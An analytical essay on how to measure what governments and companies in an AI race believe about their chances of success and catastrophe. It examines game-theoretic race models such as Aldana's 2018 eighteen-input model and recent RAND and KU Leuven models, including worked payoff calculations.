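# Estimating what the actors in an AI race believe about their chances of success and harm

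## What an actor in an AI race believes, and what it means to measure it

The EA Forum's entry *AI race* defines an AI race as a competition between rival teams to be the first to develop advanced artificial intelligence. The teams may be companies or countries, and most writers have the United States and China in mind. For about a decade, researchers have built mathematical models of such races to find out when the rivals will cut corners on safety and when they might agree to slow down. The answers depend heavily on the probability that a rival government gives to its own AI programme ending in disaster. Nobody can look up that probability, so anyone outside the government would have to estimate it.

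Governments act on how dangerous they believe the programme is, which may differ from how dangerous it really is. Similarly, a government with unfounded confidence in its engineers may race just as hard as one whose confidence is justified. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), players base their decisions on the risk they perceive. Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that stability between the great powers depends on what decision-makers expect of the technology, regardless of what it can really do. During the Cold War, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1988) warned that misperception could make very dangerous policies look safe to statesmen.

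### The race and its outcomes

An actor here is a state, company or leader whose decisions affect the race. The prize is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans; superintelligence, which might follow soon afterwards, would be far more capable. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) instead defines AGI as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. *AI's global race in the dark* (Axios, 2025) contrasts the comprehensible goal of putting a man on the moon with the AI race, in which no two companies mean the same thing by "smart". These differences make beliefs harder to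 measure, because an official who gives China a 30% chance of winning may have a different prize in mind from the person who asked.

Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that there is no race, because laggards soon copy whatever the leader discovers and so the competition has no finish line. They add that belief in a race can start one, because each side sees the other's investment as proof of hostile intent. Rendall and colleagues think that a race narrative has taken hold in the United States but doubt that China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. Whether an actor thinks it is in a race is therefore one of the beliefs to measure, along with the odds it gives to success and to harm.

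Roussel and colleagues give a race three possible outcomes: a safe win, a safe loss and a catastrophe. The actor finishes first in a safe win and the rival finishes first in a safe loss, and nothing goes badly wrong in either case. A catastrophe ruins both. In such models, a beneficial AI is one that brings its builders the gains they hoped for, though a rival may still dread it. A harmful AI is one that causes a catastrophe. Abraham and colleagues mention several ways this could happen, including AGI that nobody controls, amateurs who use AGI to make weapons of mass destruction, and instability between great powers that ends in war.

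Loss of control has the most exact definition. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) follows the 2026 AI Safety Report by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in defining it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. This need not end in extinction, even if regaining control is impossible. Someone could consistently put loss of control at 10% and extinction at 3%, so an estimate of the "chance of disaster" means little unless the speaker specifies the disaster.

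### Belief as a number

The probabilities at issue are subjective. A subjective probability is how likely a particular person thinks something is, as a number from 0 to 1. It requires no record of past cases, so an actor can give one for an AI catastrophe even though none has happened. Understanding Uncertainty's *Subjective degree of belief* gives the example of the first heart transplant. The surgeon gave the patient a 70% chance of survival, although there were no earlier operations from which to calculate a frequency.

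The classic way to turn a feeling of confidence into a number is through betting, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains. A person's degree of belief in an event is 0.2 if 0.2 units is the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 unit if the event happens and nothing otherwise.

The trouble starts when one tries it. People may bet so as to hide their real opinion. They may refuse to bet, or name a lower price for buying than for selling, in which case the belief looks more like a range than a point. And the payout may lose its value if the event occurs. During the solar eclipse of August 1999 a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world came to an end. A bet on human extinction through AI has the same flaw. One can ask instead for the price a person regards as fair, with no actual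 bet. That gets rid of the absurd payout, but also of any penalty for a careless or dishonest answer. (Forecasting researchers have payment rules that reward honest numbers, though these need an event that somebody can check.)

The real chance of harm, an actor's belief about that chance, and an analyst's estimate of that belief are easy to confuse. Suppose that a Chinese programme has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and the leadership in Beijing puts the chance at 2%. An analyst in Washington reads the speeches and concludes that the leadership puts it at 12%. The analyst's figure is close to the real chance, but it is a bad estimate of the leadership's belief, which is what the analyst set out to estimate. As a result, the analyst will expect Beijing to welcome a treaty against a danger that Beijing considers unlikely. An analyst who finds the danger obvious can easily make this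 mistake.

Beijing's 2% is a first-order belief, meaning a belief about the world. A first-order belief can also be about the other side's programme, as when Washington gives Beijing's programme a 15% chance of disaster. A second-order belief is a belief about what another actor believes, such as Washington's view that Beijing puts the figure at 12%. Washington needs the 15% to judge how much it has to fear from the Chinese programme, and the 12% to judge what Beijing will probably do. A 2018 model of a US–China race has eighteen inputs, most of them first-order probabilities, and an outsider who fills in any of them is guessing at someone else's belief.

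### Good measurements of false beliefs

A method of measuring beliefs is reliable if it gets consistent answers. For example, if a driver puts the chance of having an accident in the next twelve months at 2%, a reliable method would get 2% again a week later, and 98% if the question were about the chance of a year without an accident.

The driver's answer of 2% is valid if it is the belief that guides how the driver acts. A driver who tells an insurance salesman 2%, but will not take the children on the motorway, probably believes the chance is higher. That driver could still say 2% every week for a year, so an answer can be reliable without being valid.

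A belief is accurate if it matches the world. If 6% of drivers with the same habits, car and roads have an accident in a given year, the driver's estimate of 2% is too low. But if the driver reported that estimate honestly and acts on it every day, the measurement has succeeded even though the belief is false.

Accuracy is the hardest of these to check, since one year with or without an accident neither confirms nor refutes the 2%. The usual test is calibration, which requires that about 2% of the events to which a person gives a 2% chance happen. Calibration is an imperfect guide, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* point out. If five of a hundred drivers will crash, a forecaster who gives all hundred a 5% chance of crashing is perfectly calibrated but hasn't identified who is in danger. Another forecaster gives 20% to the five who crash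 and 1% to the rest. This second forecaster is closer to the truth about every driver, yet badly calibrated, since all of the drivers given 20% crashed.

We have no series of AI catastrophes on which to test any of this. But someone who wants to predict how two governments will behave only needs a valid measure of what those governments believe, whether or not the beliefs are true.

### Five games

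Beliefs matter to a race because they help determine which game the actors are playing, in the sense used in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice. Each of two actors can cooperate, by keeping to an agreement to slow down and take precautions, or defect, by pressing ahead alone. In the table, the first letter is the actor's own choice and the second is the rival's, so DC means that the actor defects while the rival cooperates. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, the political scientist Kenneth Oye (1985) used the games in the table to classify relations between states. Deadlock and Harmony each allow more than one ranking of the outcomes, and the table gives a typical one for each.

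| Game | Preferences, best first | What it implies for an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | DC, CC, DD, CD | Both sides would gain from one, but each does better by breaking it whatever the other does, so it needs checks and penalties. |
| Chicken | DC, CC, CD, DD | Both dread a double defection, but each hopes that the other will be the one to give way. |
| Stag Hunt | CC, DC, DD, CD | Each side will keep it as long as it trusts the other to keep it. |
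| Deadlock | DC, DD, CC, CD | There is none to be had, since both prefer an open race. |
| Harmony | CC, CD, DC, DD | None is necessary, since each side holds back anyway. |

Only the order of the payoffs matters in a game that the actors play once. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, therefore warn readers not to put much weight on the particular numbers in their payoff table. But small differences in probability can change the order, as a few invented figures show.

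An actor might value a safe win at 10, a safe loss at 0, a catastrophe at −100, and an agreement that both sides keep at 3. It might also believe that the risk of catastrophe is 5% if either side races alone and 8% if both race, and that each side is equally likely to win a joint race that avoids catastrophe. Racing alone is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 to the actor, standing aside while the rival races is worth −5, and a joint race is worth 0.92 × 5 − 0.08 × 100 = −3.4. If the rival has the same values and beliefs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

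If the believed risk of a joint race rises from 8% to 12%, the value of that race falls to −7.6, which is worse than standing aside, and the game becomes Chicken. If that risk stays at 8% but each side thinks its own solo race carries a risk of 7% instead of 5%, the value of racing alone falls to 2.3, less than the agreement is worth, and the game becomes a Stag Hunt. Differences of two and four percentage points separate three games that call for quite different diplomacy, so a method that estimates a government's belief only to the nearest ten points could not distinguish them.

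Beliefs about the other side's preferences complicate things further. Two sides may both have Stag Hunt preferences while each believes the other has Prisoner's Dilemma preferences. Each then expects the other to defect, and defects in self-defence. The psychologist Scott Plous, in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1985), called this mismatch a "perceptual dilemma" and argued that it might describe the nuclear arms race better than the Prisoner's Dilemma did. The two situations look alike from outside because both sides arm in either case.

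### Evidence, and whose belief it is evidence of

Evidence about such beliefs comes from what actors say, what they do, and what observers predict about them. Speeches, interviews and surveys are the most direct evidence, but actors may misreport their beliefs in them. A company that wants investment, or a government that wants its rival to slow down, has reasons to state a different probability from the one it believes.

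Conduct is harder to fake but also harder to interpret. In the example above, an actor whose rival is already racing does best to race too if it puts the risk of catastrophe from a joint race below about 9.5%. If it valued a catastrophe at −50 instead of −100, that threshold would rise to about 13.6%. So the decision to race gives at most an upper limit on the actor's estimate of the risk, and observers can't calculate that limit without knowing how bad the actor thinks a catastrophe would be. They also can't tell from conduct alone which game the actors are playing. Oye passes on a colleague's advice that analysts who see conflict should consider Deadlock before asking why two states failed to act on a common interest.

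Observers' predictions are useful when researchers can't question the actors directly. For *The Nuclear Arms Race* (1993), Plous asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate the preferences of Soviet and American leaders. These estimates primarily measure what the observers believe, and they measure what the leaders believe only if the observers are good judges of them.

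All of this assumes that each actor has a single belief to estimate. Abraham and colleagues treat each country as one player and assume that both players see the benefits and risks the same way, but they acknowledge that the real competition consists of overlapping races among states, firms and researchers, each with their own incentives. A government includes a leader, ministries, armed forces and intelligence services. A company has a chief executive, a board, investors and a safety team, and there is no reason to expect the safety team's estimates of the odds to match the chief executive's.

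Averaging does not solve this. If half of a cabinet puts the risk at 1% and the other half at 40%, the mean is 20.5%, which no minister believes. Voting can also fail. Suppose three officials agree to race only if the rival is close behind and their own system is safe enough. One official accepts both claims, another accepts only that the rival is close, and the third accepts only that the system is safe. If they vote on each claim separately, both pass two to one, so the committee races. A direct vote on whether to race fails two to one, because only one official thinks both conditions hold. The officials' beliefs are the same in both cases, so it is hard to say which result reflects what the committee believes.

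The beliefs that matter for the race are presumably those of whoever makes the decisions. One person may decide on export controls and another on whether to halt a training run, and either could be replaced after an election or a boardroom dispute. An estimate that attributes a probability to "Beijing" or to a company is therefore incomplete unless it names the person or office that holds the belief and explains how much that person's opinion determines what the organisation does.

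## A 2018 model of a US–China race and its eighteen inputs

The model with eighteen inputs comes from Ehrik Aldana's essay *A Theory of International AI Coordination*, which the Yale Review of International Studies published in June 2018. It won an honourable mention in an undergraduate competition with more than 100 entries, according to the journal's *Announcing the 2018 Acheson Prize Winners* (2018). The essay has some arithmetic errors, but Aldana states every belief on which the answer depends, so readers can work out how precisely someone would have to measure those beliefs.

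Aldana asks whether the United States and China would keep to an "AI Coordination Regime", an agreement that sets, monitors and enforces safety standards for AI development. Each side can cooperate by developing AI within the agreement, or defect by also running its own programme outside it. Aldana wants to know which game the two sides are playing because the remedy depends on it. This idea comes from *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson 2011, first printed in 1985), which compares unilateral restraint, tacit bargaining and formal negotiation as ways of slowing an arms race.

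### The eighteen inputs

Each actor supplies nine of the inputs.

| Kind of input | Number | What each actor has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 12 | The chance of a beneficial AI, and the chance of a harmful one, from its own programme, from the rival's programme and from the agreement |
| Shares | 2 | The fraction of the agreement's benefits that it expects to receive |
| Benefits | 2 | How much a beneficial AI would be worth to it |
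| Harms | 2 | How bad a harmful AI would be for it |

Four of the twelve probabilities concern the agreement, and these may be the hardest to measure, because no such agreement exists. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, as Rediff reported in *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But an incident channel does much less than a body that sets and enforces standards would. An official who estimates the chance that "the agreement" produces a harmful AI must first imagine the agreement, and two officials who imagine different ones will give different numbers even if they agree about AI.

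The share of the benefits that an actor expects also depends on how likely it thinks it is to develop AI first. Aldana gives the example of an agreement under which whoever develops AI first gets 60% of the benefits and the other side gets 40%. An actor that gives itself an 80% chance of coming first expects a share of 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%. If both actors are that confident, their expected shares add up to 112%.

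Aldana's eighteen inputs include each actor's belief that its rival will build a *beneficial* AI, but neither of these two beliefs appears in the payoff formulas. The model therefore makes a strange assumption for a race, that an actor loses nothing when the other side succeeds safely.

### The four payoffs

For either actor, Aldana's payoffs reduce to three quantities. Let *r* be the expected value of the agreement, which is the chance that it produces a beneficial AI, times the actor's share, times the benefit, minus the chance that it produces a harmful AI times the harm. Let *s* be the stand-alone value of the actor's own programme, which is its chance of a beneficial AI times the benefit, minus its chance of a harmful AI times the harm. Let *x* be the expected harm from the rival's programme, which is its chance of a harmful AI times the harm.

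To illustrate Chicken, Aldana uses a benefit of 10 and a harm of 9. Both actors believe the agreement has a 90% chance of producing a beneficial AI and a 10% chance of producing a harmful one, and each expects to receive half of the benefits. They give each separate programme a 50% chance of either outcome. So *r* is 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 × 9 = 3.6, *s* is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 9 = 0.5, and *x* is 0.5 × 9 = 4.5.

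| Outcome | Payoff to the actor | In the Chicken example |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | *r* | 3.6 |
| The actor defects alone | *r* + *s* | 4.1 |
| The rival defects alone | *r* − *x* | −0.9 |
| Both defect | *s* − *x* | −4.0 |

An actor that defects alone gets *r* + *s*, which is everything the agreement gives it plus whatever its own programme brings. This assumption matters a great deal. Aldana has in mind covert cheating, where the cheat keeps collecting its share.

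Aldana also holds that the danger is greatest when both sides defect, because racing teams skimp on precautions. The sample numbers don't include this effect. Each programme has the same 50% chance of causing harm whether or not the other side is racing, and joint defection is worse only because there are two dangerous programmes instead of one. The formulas then add the two harms together, which treats a catastrophe that ruins both countries as something that could happen twice. If the risks are independent and a catastrophe counts only once, the payoffs in the table become 3.6, 4.55, −0.45 and −1.75. Their order is the same, so this shortcut doesn't undermine the example.

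### Which game arises when

Aldana illustrates the games with numerical examples but does not derive their general conditions, which follow from the four payoffs in a few lines. Suppose *x* is positive, so the actor sees some danger in the rival's programme.

If the rival cooperates, defecting changes the actor's payoff from *r* to *r* + *s*, so it pays whenever *s* is positive. If the rival defects, the actor chooses between *r* − *x* and *s* − *x*, so defecting pays whenever *s* is greater than *r*. And the actor prefers joint cooperation to joint defection whenever *r* is greater than *s* − *x*, or in other words whenever *s* is less than *r* + *x*. These three comparisons settle the game. (The table assumes that *r* + *x* is positive, as it is in all of Aldana's examples.)

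| Game | Condition |
|---|---|
| Deadlock | *s* is greater than *r* + *x* |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | *s* is positive and lies between *r* and *r* + *x* |
| Chicken | *s* lies between 0 and *r* |
| Stag Hunt | *s* is negative but greater than *r* |
| Harmony | *s* is less than both 0 and *r* |

Suppose an actor grows more worried about its own programme, so that *s* falls while *r* and *x* stay the same. The actor moves from Deadlock to the Prisoner's Dilemma, then to Chicken if *r* is positive or a Stag Hunt if *r* is negative, and finally to Harmony. Each move swaps two neighbouring outcomes in the actor's ranking. *From Tragedy to Win-win* (Bruns, 2018) uses such swaps to map how one game turns into another. For example, swapping the two worst outcomes of a Prisoner's Dilemma gives Chicken, and swapping the two best gives a Stag Hunt.

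The harm an actor expects from its rival's programme drops out of the first two comparisons, so in this model it never affects whether the actor should race. It only affects whether the actor prefers an agreement to a joint race, which is the difference between a Prisoner's Dilemma and Deadlock.

This is a problem for Aldana's suggestion that one side in a Prisoner's Dilemma could signal restraint on its own, perhaps by banning AI weapons at home. An actor with the values from the Chicken example might instead believe that its own programme has only a 20% chance of causing harm and an 80% chance of succeeding. Its *s* would then be 6.2, which is less than *r* + *x* = 8.1, so it would be in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the rival's restraint persuaded it that the rival's programme also had only a 20% chance of causing harm, *x* would fall to 1.8 and *r* + *x* to 5.4, and the actor would be in Deadlock.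 It would still race, but it would no longer want an agreement.

### A Stag Hunt that is really a Harmony

Aldana's numbers for the Stag Hunt use a benefit of 7 and a harm of 17. They produce these payoffs:

| | Both cooperate | The actor defects alone | The rival defects alone | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor A | 0.19 | −4.81 | −4.91 | −10.1 |
| Actor B | 2.71 | 2.51 | −7.49 | −10.4 |

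The game is Harmony for both actors because each does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. If B defects, A gets −4.91 by cooperating and −10.1 by defecting. If A defects, B gets −7.49 by cooperating and −10.4 by defecting. In a Stag Hunt, each would instead do better by defecting if the other defected.

Bruns calls this exact ranking Concord, while *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (2025) uses "Harmony" for a ranking in which cooperating alone comes second. In both rankings, cooperation is the better choice whatever the other side does. Aldana's description of the Stag Hunt makes the same mistake as the essay's numbers. It calls cooperation the dominant strategy, meaning the best one whatever the rival does, but a Stag Hunt has no dominant strategy. Aldana recommends that the sides in a Stag Hunt negotiate and convince each other of their peaceful intentions,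 but neither side would need convincing under the essay's own numbers.

The essay's example of a Prisoner's Dilemma also has a problem. It gives actor B 3.2 if both cooperate, 9 if B defects alone, 0.8 if A defects alone and 2.6 if both defect. The first three figures imply that *s* is 5.8 and *x* is 2.4, which makes joint defection worth 3.4 to B, not 2.6. Since 3.4 is more than B gets from joint cooperation, B is in Deadlock and has no use for an agreement, unless the misprint is in one of the first three figures. Aldana chose every input and still mislabeled at least one of the four examples, and probably two, so an analyst who has to guess the inputs is unlikely to do better.

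The formulas can produce a real Stag Hunt, but only if *r* is negative, which means that the agreement has negative expected value. Suppose the benefit is 10, the harm is 12 and each separate programme has even odds, while the agreement splits the benefits equally and improves the odds only to 60–40. Then *r* is −1.8, *s* is −1 and *x* is 6. The payoffs are −1.8 if both cooperate, −2.8 for defecting alone, −7 if both defect and −7.8 for cooperating alone, which is the order a Stag Hunt requires. Because all four payoffs are negative, both governments would be better off if nobody built the technology, but the agreement would only make building it slightly safer.

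People who call the AI race a stag hunt have a more optimistic situation in mind than the one in Aldana's model. Babic and Wong (2026), in a commentary in *Fortune*, argue that American and Chinese cooperation would let both sides avoid dangerous mistakes and gain from each other. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, and if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the stag escapes. In Aldana's model, the hunter who leaves gets the rabbit and still gets a share of the stag.

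Suppose instead that the agreement collapses as soon as either side breaks it. The actor then gets *s* for defecting alone and −*x* if the rival defects alone, while the other two payoffs stay the same. With the numbers from the Chicken example, joint cooperation is worth 3.6, defecting alone 0.5, joint defection −4 and cooperating alone −4.5. That is a Stag Hunt, and the agreement has a positive value. Every case that was Chicken under Aldana's rule becomes a Stag Hunt under this one. The beliefs about AI are the same in both versions, which differ only in whether a cheat can stay in the agreement unnoticed. An analyst who measured all eighteen inputs perfectly could therefore still identify the wrong game.

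### How much a measurement error matters

The Chicken example also shows how an error in a single probability affects the answer. In Aldana's sample tables, the chances of benefit and harm always add up to 1. On that assumption, if *p* is the actor's probability that its own programme ends in harm, *s* is 10 × (1 − *p*) − 9 × *p*, or 10 − 19*p*. With *r* held at 3.6 and *x* at 4.5, the actor is in Deadlock if *p* is below 10%, in a Prisoner's Dilemma from 10% to about 34%, in Chicken from about 34% to about 53%, and in Harmony above that.

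Aldana's figure of 50% is thus less than three points from Harmony. With a margin of error of ten points either way, an analyst who estimated it at 45% could not tell whether the actor would race if its rival held back, and one who estimated it at 30% could not tell whether the actor would give way to a rival that raced. With that margin, every estimate from 1% to 62% is consistent with at least two games, except those between about 20% and 23%.

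This is the easy case, in which the analyst knows the other inputs exactly. The next table changes one of them at a time and shows the values of *p*, in per cent, at which each game arises.

| Change to the Chicken example | Deadlock | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | below 10 | 10–34 | 34–53 | never | above 53 |
| The actor thinks the rival's programme exactly as risky as its own | below 23 | 23–34 | 34–53 | never | above 53 |
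| The actor's programme has a 20% chance of coming to nothing | never | below 23 | 23–42 | never | above 42 |
| The agreement has a 40% chance of harm instead of 10% | below 32 | 32–53 | never | 53–56 | above 56 |
| A harmful AI is as bad as 90 instead of 9 | never | below 10 | never | 10–14.5 | above 14.5 |

An actor that thinks its own programme has a 30% chance of causing harm is in a Prisoner's Dilemma in the first two rows. With the same estimate, it is in Chicken if its programme has a fair chance of simply failing, in Deadlock if it has a low opinion of the agreement, and in Harmony if it thinks a catastrophe would be extremely bad. So knowing exactly how likely a government thinks disaster is would help little in predicting its behaviour.

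The last row seems the most realistic for anyone considering human extinction. Aldana sets the harm at 9 and the benefit at 10, so a good outcome would more than make up for the harm. When the harm is nine times the benefit, all the transitions between games happen below 15%, and the Stag Hunt occupies a band less than five points wide. Methods of measuring belief would therefore have to be most precise at the low end of the scale.

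So far both sides have had the same beliefs, but a difference of ten percentage points can put them in different games and decide which one backs down. Suppose that, with the other values unchanged, A believes its own programme has a 30% chance of causing harm and B believes its own has a 40% chance. A then has the preferences of a Prisoner's Dilemma and races whatever B does. B has the preferences of Chicken, so it gives way and gets −0.9 instead of the −2.1 it would get by racing too. Bruns calls this combination of preferences Called Bluff. A gets its best outcome and B its second worst.

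A similar imbalance complicates Aldana's main policy idea, which is to persuade the public or elites that AI could be catastrophic. If this works on both governments, they may end up in Harmony, which is even better than the Stag Hunt that Aldana hoped for. But it has to work on both. Suppose it works only on B, which now puts the risk of its own programme at 60% and cooperates whatever A does. A still puts the risk of its own programme at 50% and has Chicken preferences, so it does best to race alone, which leaves B worse off.

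### A race that nobody loses

Aldana writes that the first to develop advanced AI will have a decisive advantage, yet the payoffs for racing include no prize for coming first. Both sides can build a beneficial AI and enjoy it in full. By contrast, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which Aldana cites for the danger of racing, models several teams competing to build the first AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's safety level.

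A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if anybody causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team builds a safe AI, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If there are two teams whose capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's, the formulas give a 50% chance of disaster when enmity is 1 and 0% when it is 0.5. An outsider would therefore want to know how much each side would mind losing, but none of Aldana's eighteen inputs covers that.

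The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know. At an enmity of 0.5, it is zero if they don't know any team's capability and about 56% if each knows only its own, because a team that finds itself weak will take risks to catch up. If the teams also know each other's capabilities, it is about 42%. Armstrong and colleagues work through all three cases, while Aldana assumes that both actors know everything about each other's preferences and conduct.

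### Private beliefs and perfect information

Aldana admits that the inputs are hard to work with, and doubts that even the actors could quantify their own capacity, the risks, or the size of the benefits and harms. Aldana still argues that it is worthwhile to forecast these values from whatever imperfect information we have.

The reply is reasonable if the actors have beliefs but find them hard to express as numbers. A minister may firmly believe that the programme is "probably safe", and a patient interviewer might narrow that down to a 5% to 20% chance of harm. But a minister who has never thought about it will make up a number when asked, and might give another interviewer a different one. Such an estimate could suggest almost any game, because the thresholds can be very close together.

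An easier way to find out which game an actor is in is to ask directly about the three comparisons that determine it. An interviewer could ask officials whether they would run a programme outside the agreement if the other side kept to it, whether they would do so if the other side did not, and whether they would prefer an open race or an agreement that both sides keep. The answers identify the game without any probability estimates. However, an official can still lie, and estimating how close an official is to changing an answer requires the probabilities behind it.

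The assumption of perfect information fits badly with a model built on private beliefs. To know B's preferences, A has to know at least how B ranks the four outcomes, and that ranking can depend on whether B puts a risk at 50% or 55%. A would therefore have to measure B's beliefs with a precision that Aldana thinks B could hardly reach by introspection. The model of Abraham and colleagues avoids part of this difficulty by giving both countries the same perceptions, but Aldana allows the two sides to disagree. In the supposed Stag Hunt, A gives its own programme a 50% chance of producing a beneficial AI and B gives A's programme 40%. Under perfect information each side would know about the disagreement, and Aldana doesn't explain why neither would change its mind.

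Downs and colleagues, from whom Aldana takes the idea of matching the remedy to the game, allow for states that misrepresent their preferences and for imperfect intelligence about those preferences. Aldana acknowledges that the model leaves out differences in how much the actors know, but the essay's practical advice depends on such differences. Aldana recommends that a national leader publicly and dramatically declare an understanding of the danger and a willingness to negotiate, which a rival with perfect information would already know.

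## Race models of 2025 and 2026, and what happens when rivals misjudge each other

Newer models of an AI race need far fewer inputs than Aldana's eighteen. Some inputs are unnecessary because they never affect the choice to race, but others are unnecessary only because the modellers make convenient assumptions about the technology or the rivals' beliefs.

### One threshold instead of eighteen inputs

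Suppose two countries can each build superintelligence or hold back, and only the first system to arrive matters. If neither builds, both get 0. A country that is first with a safe system gains *W*, and its rival loses *L*. If the first system causes a catastrophe, both lose *D*. Let *p* be the probability a country assigns to the first system causing a catastrophe, whichever country builds it.

If the rival holds back, building is worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*. That is positive only if *p* is below a threshold:

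*p\** = *W* / (*W* + *D*)

If the rival builds, catastrophe is equally likely whether or not the country also builds, so the country does better to build and have some chance of winning. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma when *p* is below *p\** and a Stag Hunt when *p* is above it, as long as losing is at least as bad as winning is good.

| How bad a catastrophe is | *p\** |
|---|---|
| As bad as winning is good (*D* = *W*) | 50% |
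| 9 times as bad (*D* = 9*W*) | 10% |
| 99 times as bad (*D* = 99*W*) | 1% |

A government that thinks extinction would be vastly worse than victory would be good can thus have Stag Hunt preferences even if it considers extinction unlikely. The threshold also doesn't contain *L*, so dread of the other side's victory cannot turn a Stag Hunt back into a Prisoner's Dilemma. (*L* does matter at the bottom of the scale. If losing costs nothing and *D* is 9*W*, the game is Deadlock when *p* is below about 5%.)

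The formula is short because it assumes that a joint race is no more dangerous than a solo one. If each of the two systems instead carries an independent 15% risk of catastrophe, the risk of a joint race is almost 28%. With *D* at 9*W* and *L* equal to *W*, each country would rather lose safely than join such a race, so the Stag Hunt becomes Harmony. An analyst who uses *p\** therefore also needs to know whether the government believes that two programmes are riskier than one.

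Other modellers get a Prisoner's Dilemma by leaving catastrophe out of the payoffs. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), each side's payoff is its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Safety work slows capability growth, so each side skimps on it. Beliefs about the danger can't change that result, because the payoffs don't include the danger. The model fits a government that cares only about its relative position, but an analyst would have to find out whether a given government is like that.

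### The RAND model and its shared perceptions

In the model by Abraham and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, two countries each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one with less attention to risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI, and it gets a payoff of *A* while the other gets *B*. Countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for the extra danger.

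Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain exceeds *c*, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If it is less than *c*, the modellers call the game a coordination game, and its payoffs have the order of a Stag Hunt. For example, if *A* is 10 and *B* is 2, the threshold for *c* is 1.6 when *x* is 0.3 and 3.2 when *x* is 0.1. So a government's view of how much accelerating improves its chances can matter as much as its view of the danger.

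If either country accelerates, both bear the whole cost *c*, so the other gains no safety by holding back. This is why Chicken appears only under conditions that Abraham and colleagues consider unrealistic, such as a slower pace improving a country's chance of winning. But they also list as a limit of the model that two accelerating countries may create more risk than one. A large enough increase in risk would produce Chicken. With *x* at 0.3 and *c* at 1, the second country's acceleration would have to add more than 1.6 to the cost.

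In a version with many rounds, AGI has some chance of arriving in each round, and the countries earn interim returns until it does. If each country permanently chooses one pace, joint restraint can hold even when *c* is too low to sustain it in the one-round game, provided that restraint earns higher interim returns than accelerating alone. For example, if *c* falls 0.6 short of the threshold and AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in each round, restraint must earn 0.6 more per round. If the chance is 10%, about 0.07 more is enough. Whether restraint holds therefore also depends on how soon the countries believe AGI will come.

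By assumption, the two countries share all these beliefs. Suppose instead that one government puts *c* at 3 and the other puts it at 1, with the threshold at 1.6. The less worried government accelerates whatever its rival does. The more worried one then accelerates too, because restraint would prevent nothing. In Aldana's model, a similar disagreement led the worried side to give way. The less worried government races in both models, but the worried government's response depends on whether it thinks a second racer adds to the danger.

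Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that differing perceptions would change the countries' choices. The cooperation they hope for depends on both governments coming to believe that the risks exceed the benefits of being first. Averaging the two governments' beliefs would not reveal whether they both do. In the example, the average *c* is 2, which is above the threshold, yet both countries race.

### The KU Leuven model and its 15% risk

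Roussel and colleagues, mostly at KU Leuven in Belgium, ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in each state's own interest. Each of two states either races or pauses, depending on the capability gap between them, the winner's advantage, the uncertainty of the technology, and the harm from a catastrophe, *C*, measured as a multiple of the value of a safe win. Racing always carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. A "pause" in the formulas is only a delay for safety, since one of the two states still wins in the end.

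These inputs lead to four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, each state pauses whatever the other does. In Trust, each pauses if it expects the other to, as in a Stag Hunt. In Preemption, both race. In Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

This table shows the values of *C* that produce each world. The first row comes from Roussel and colleagues' formulas, assuming two equally capable states, a winner who takes everything, and the low level of technological uncertainty they use for their main illustration. The other rows replace the 15% with 5%.

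| Risk of racing | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | below 1.6 | 1.6–8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 5%, with a smaller gain in speed | below 2.9 | 2.9–5.2 | above 5.2 |
| 5%, with the same gain in speed | below 6.8 | 6.8–32 | above 32 |

The table has two rows for 5% because the model uses one number for both risk and speed. A state that takes a smaller risk also gains less speed, so lowering the risk in the formulas automatically makes racing less tempting. A government might well believe that racing is fairly safe and very fast, and the last row is closer to that view.

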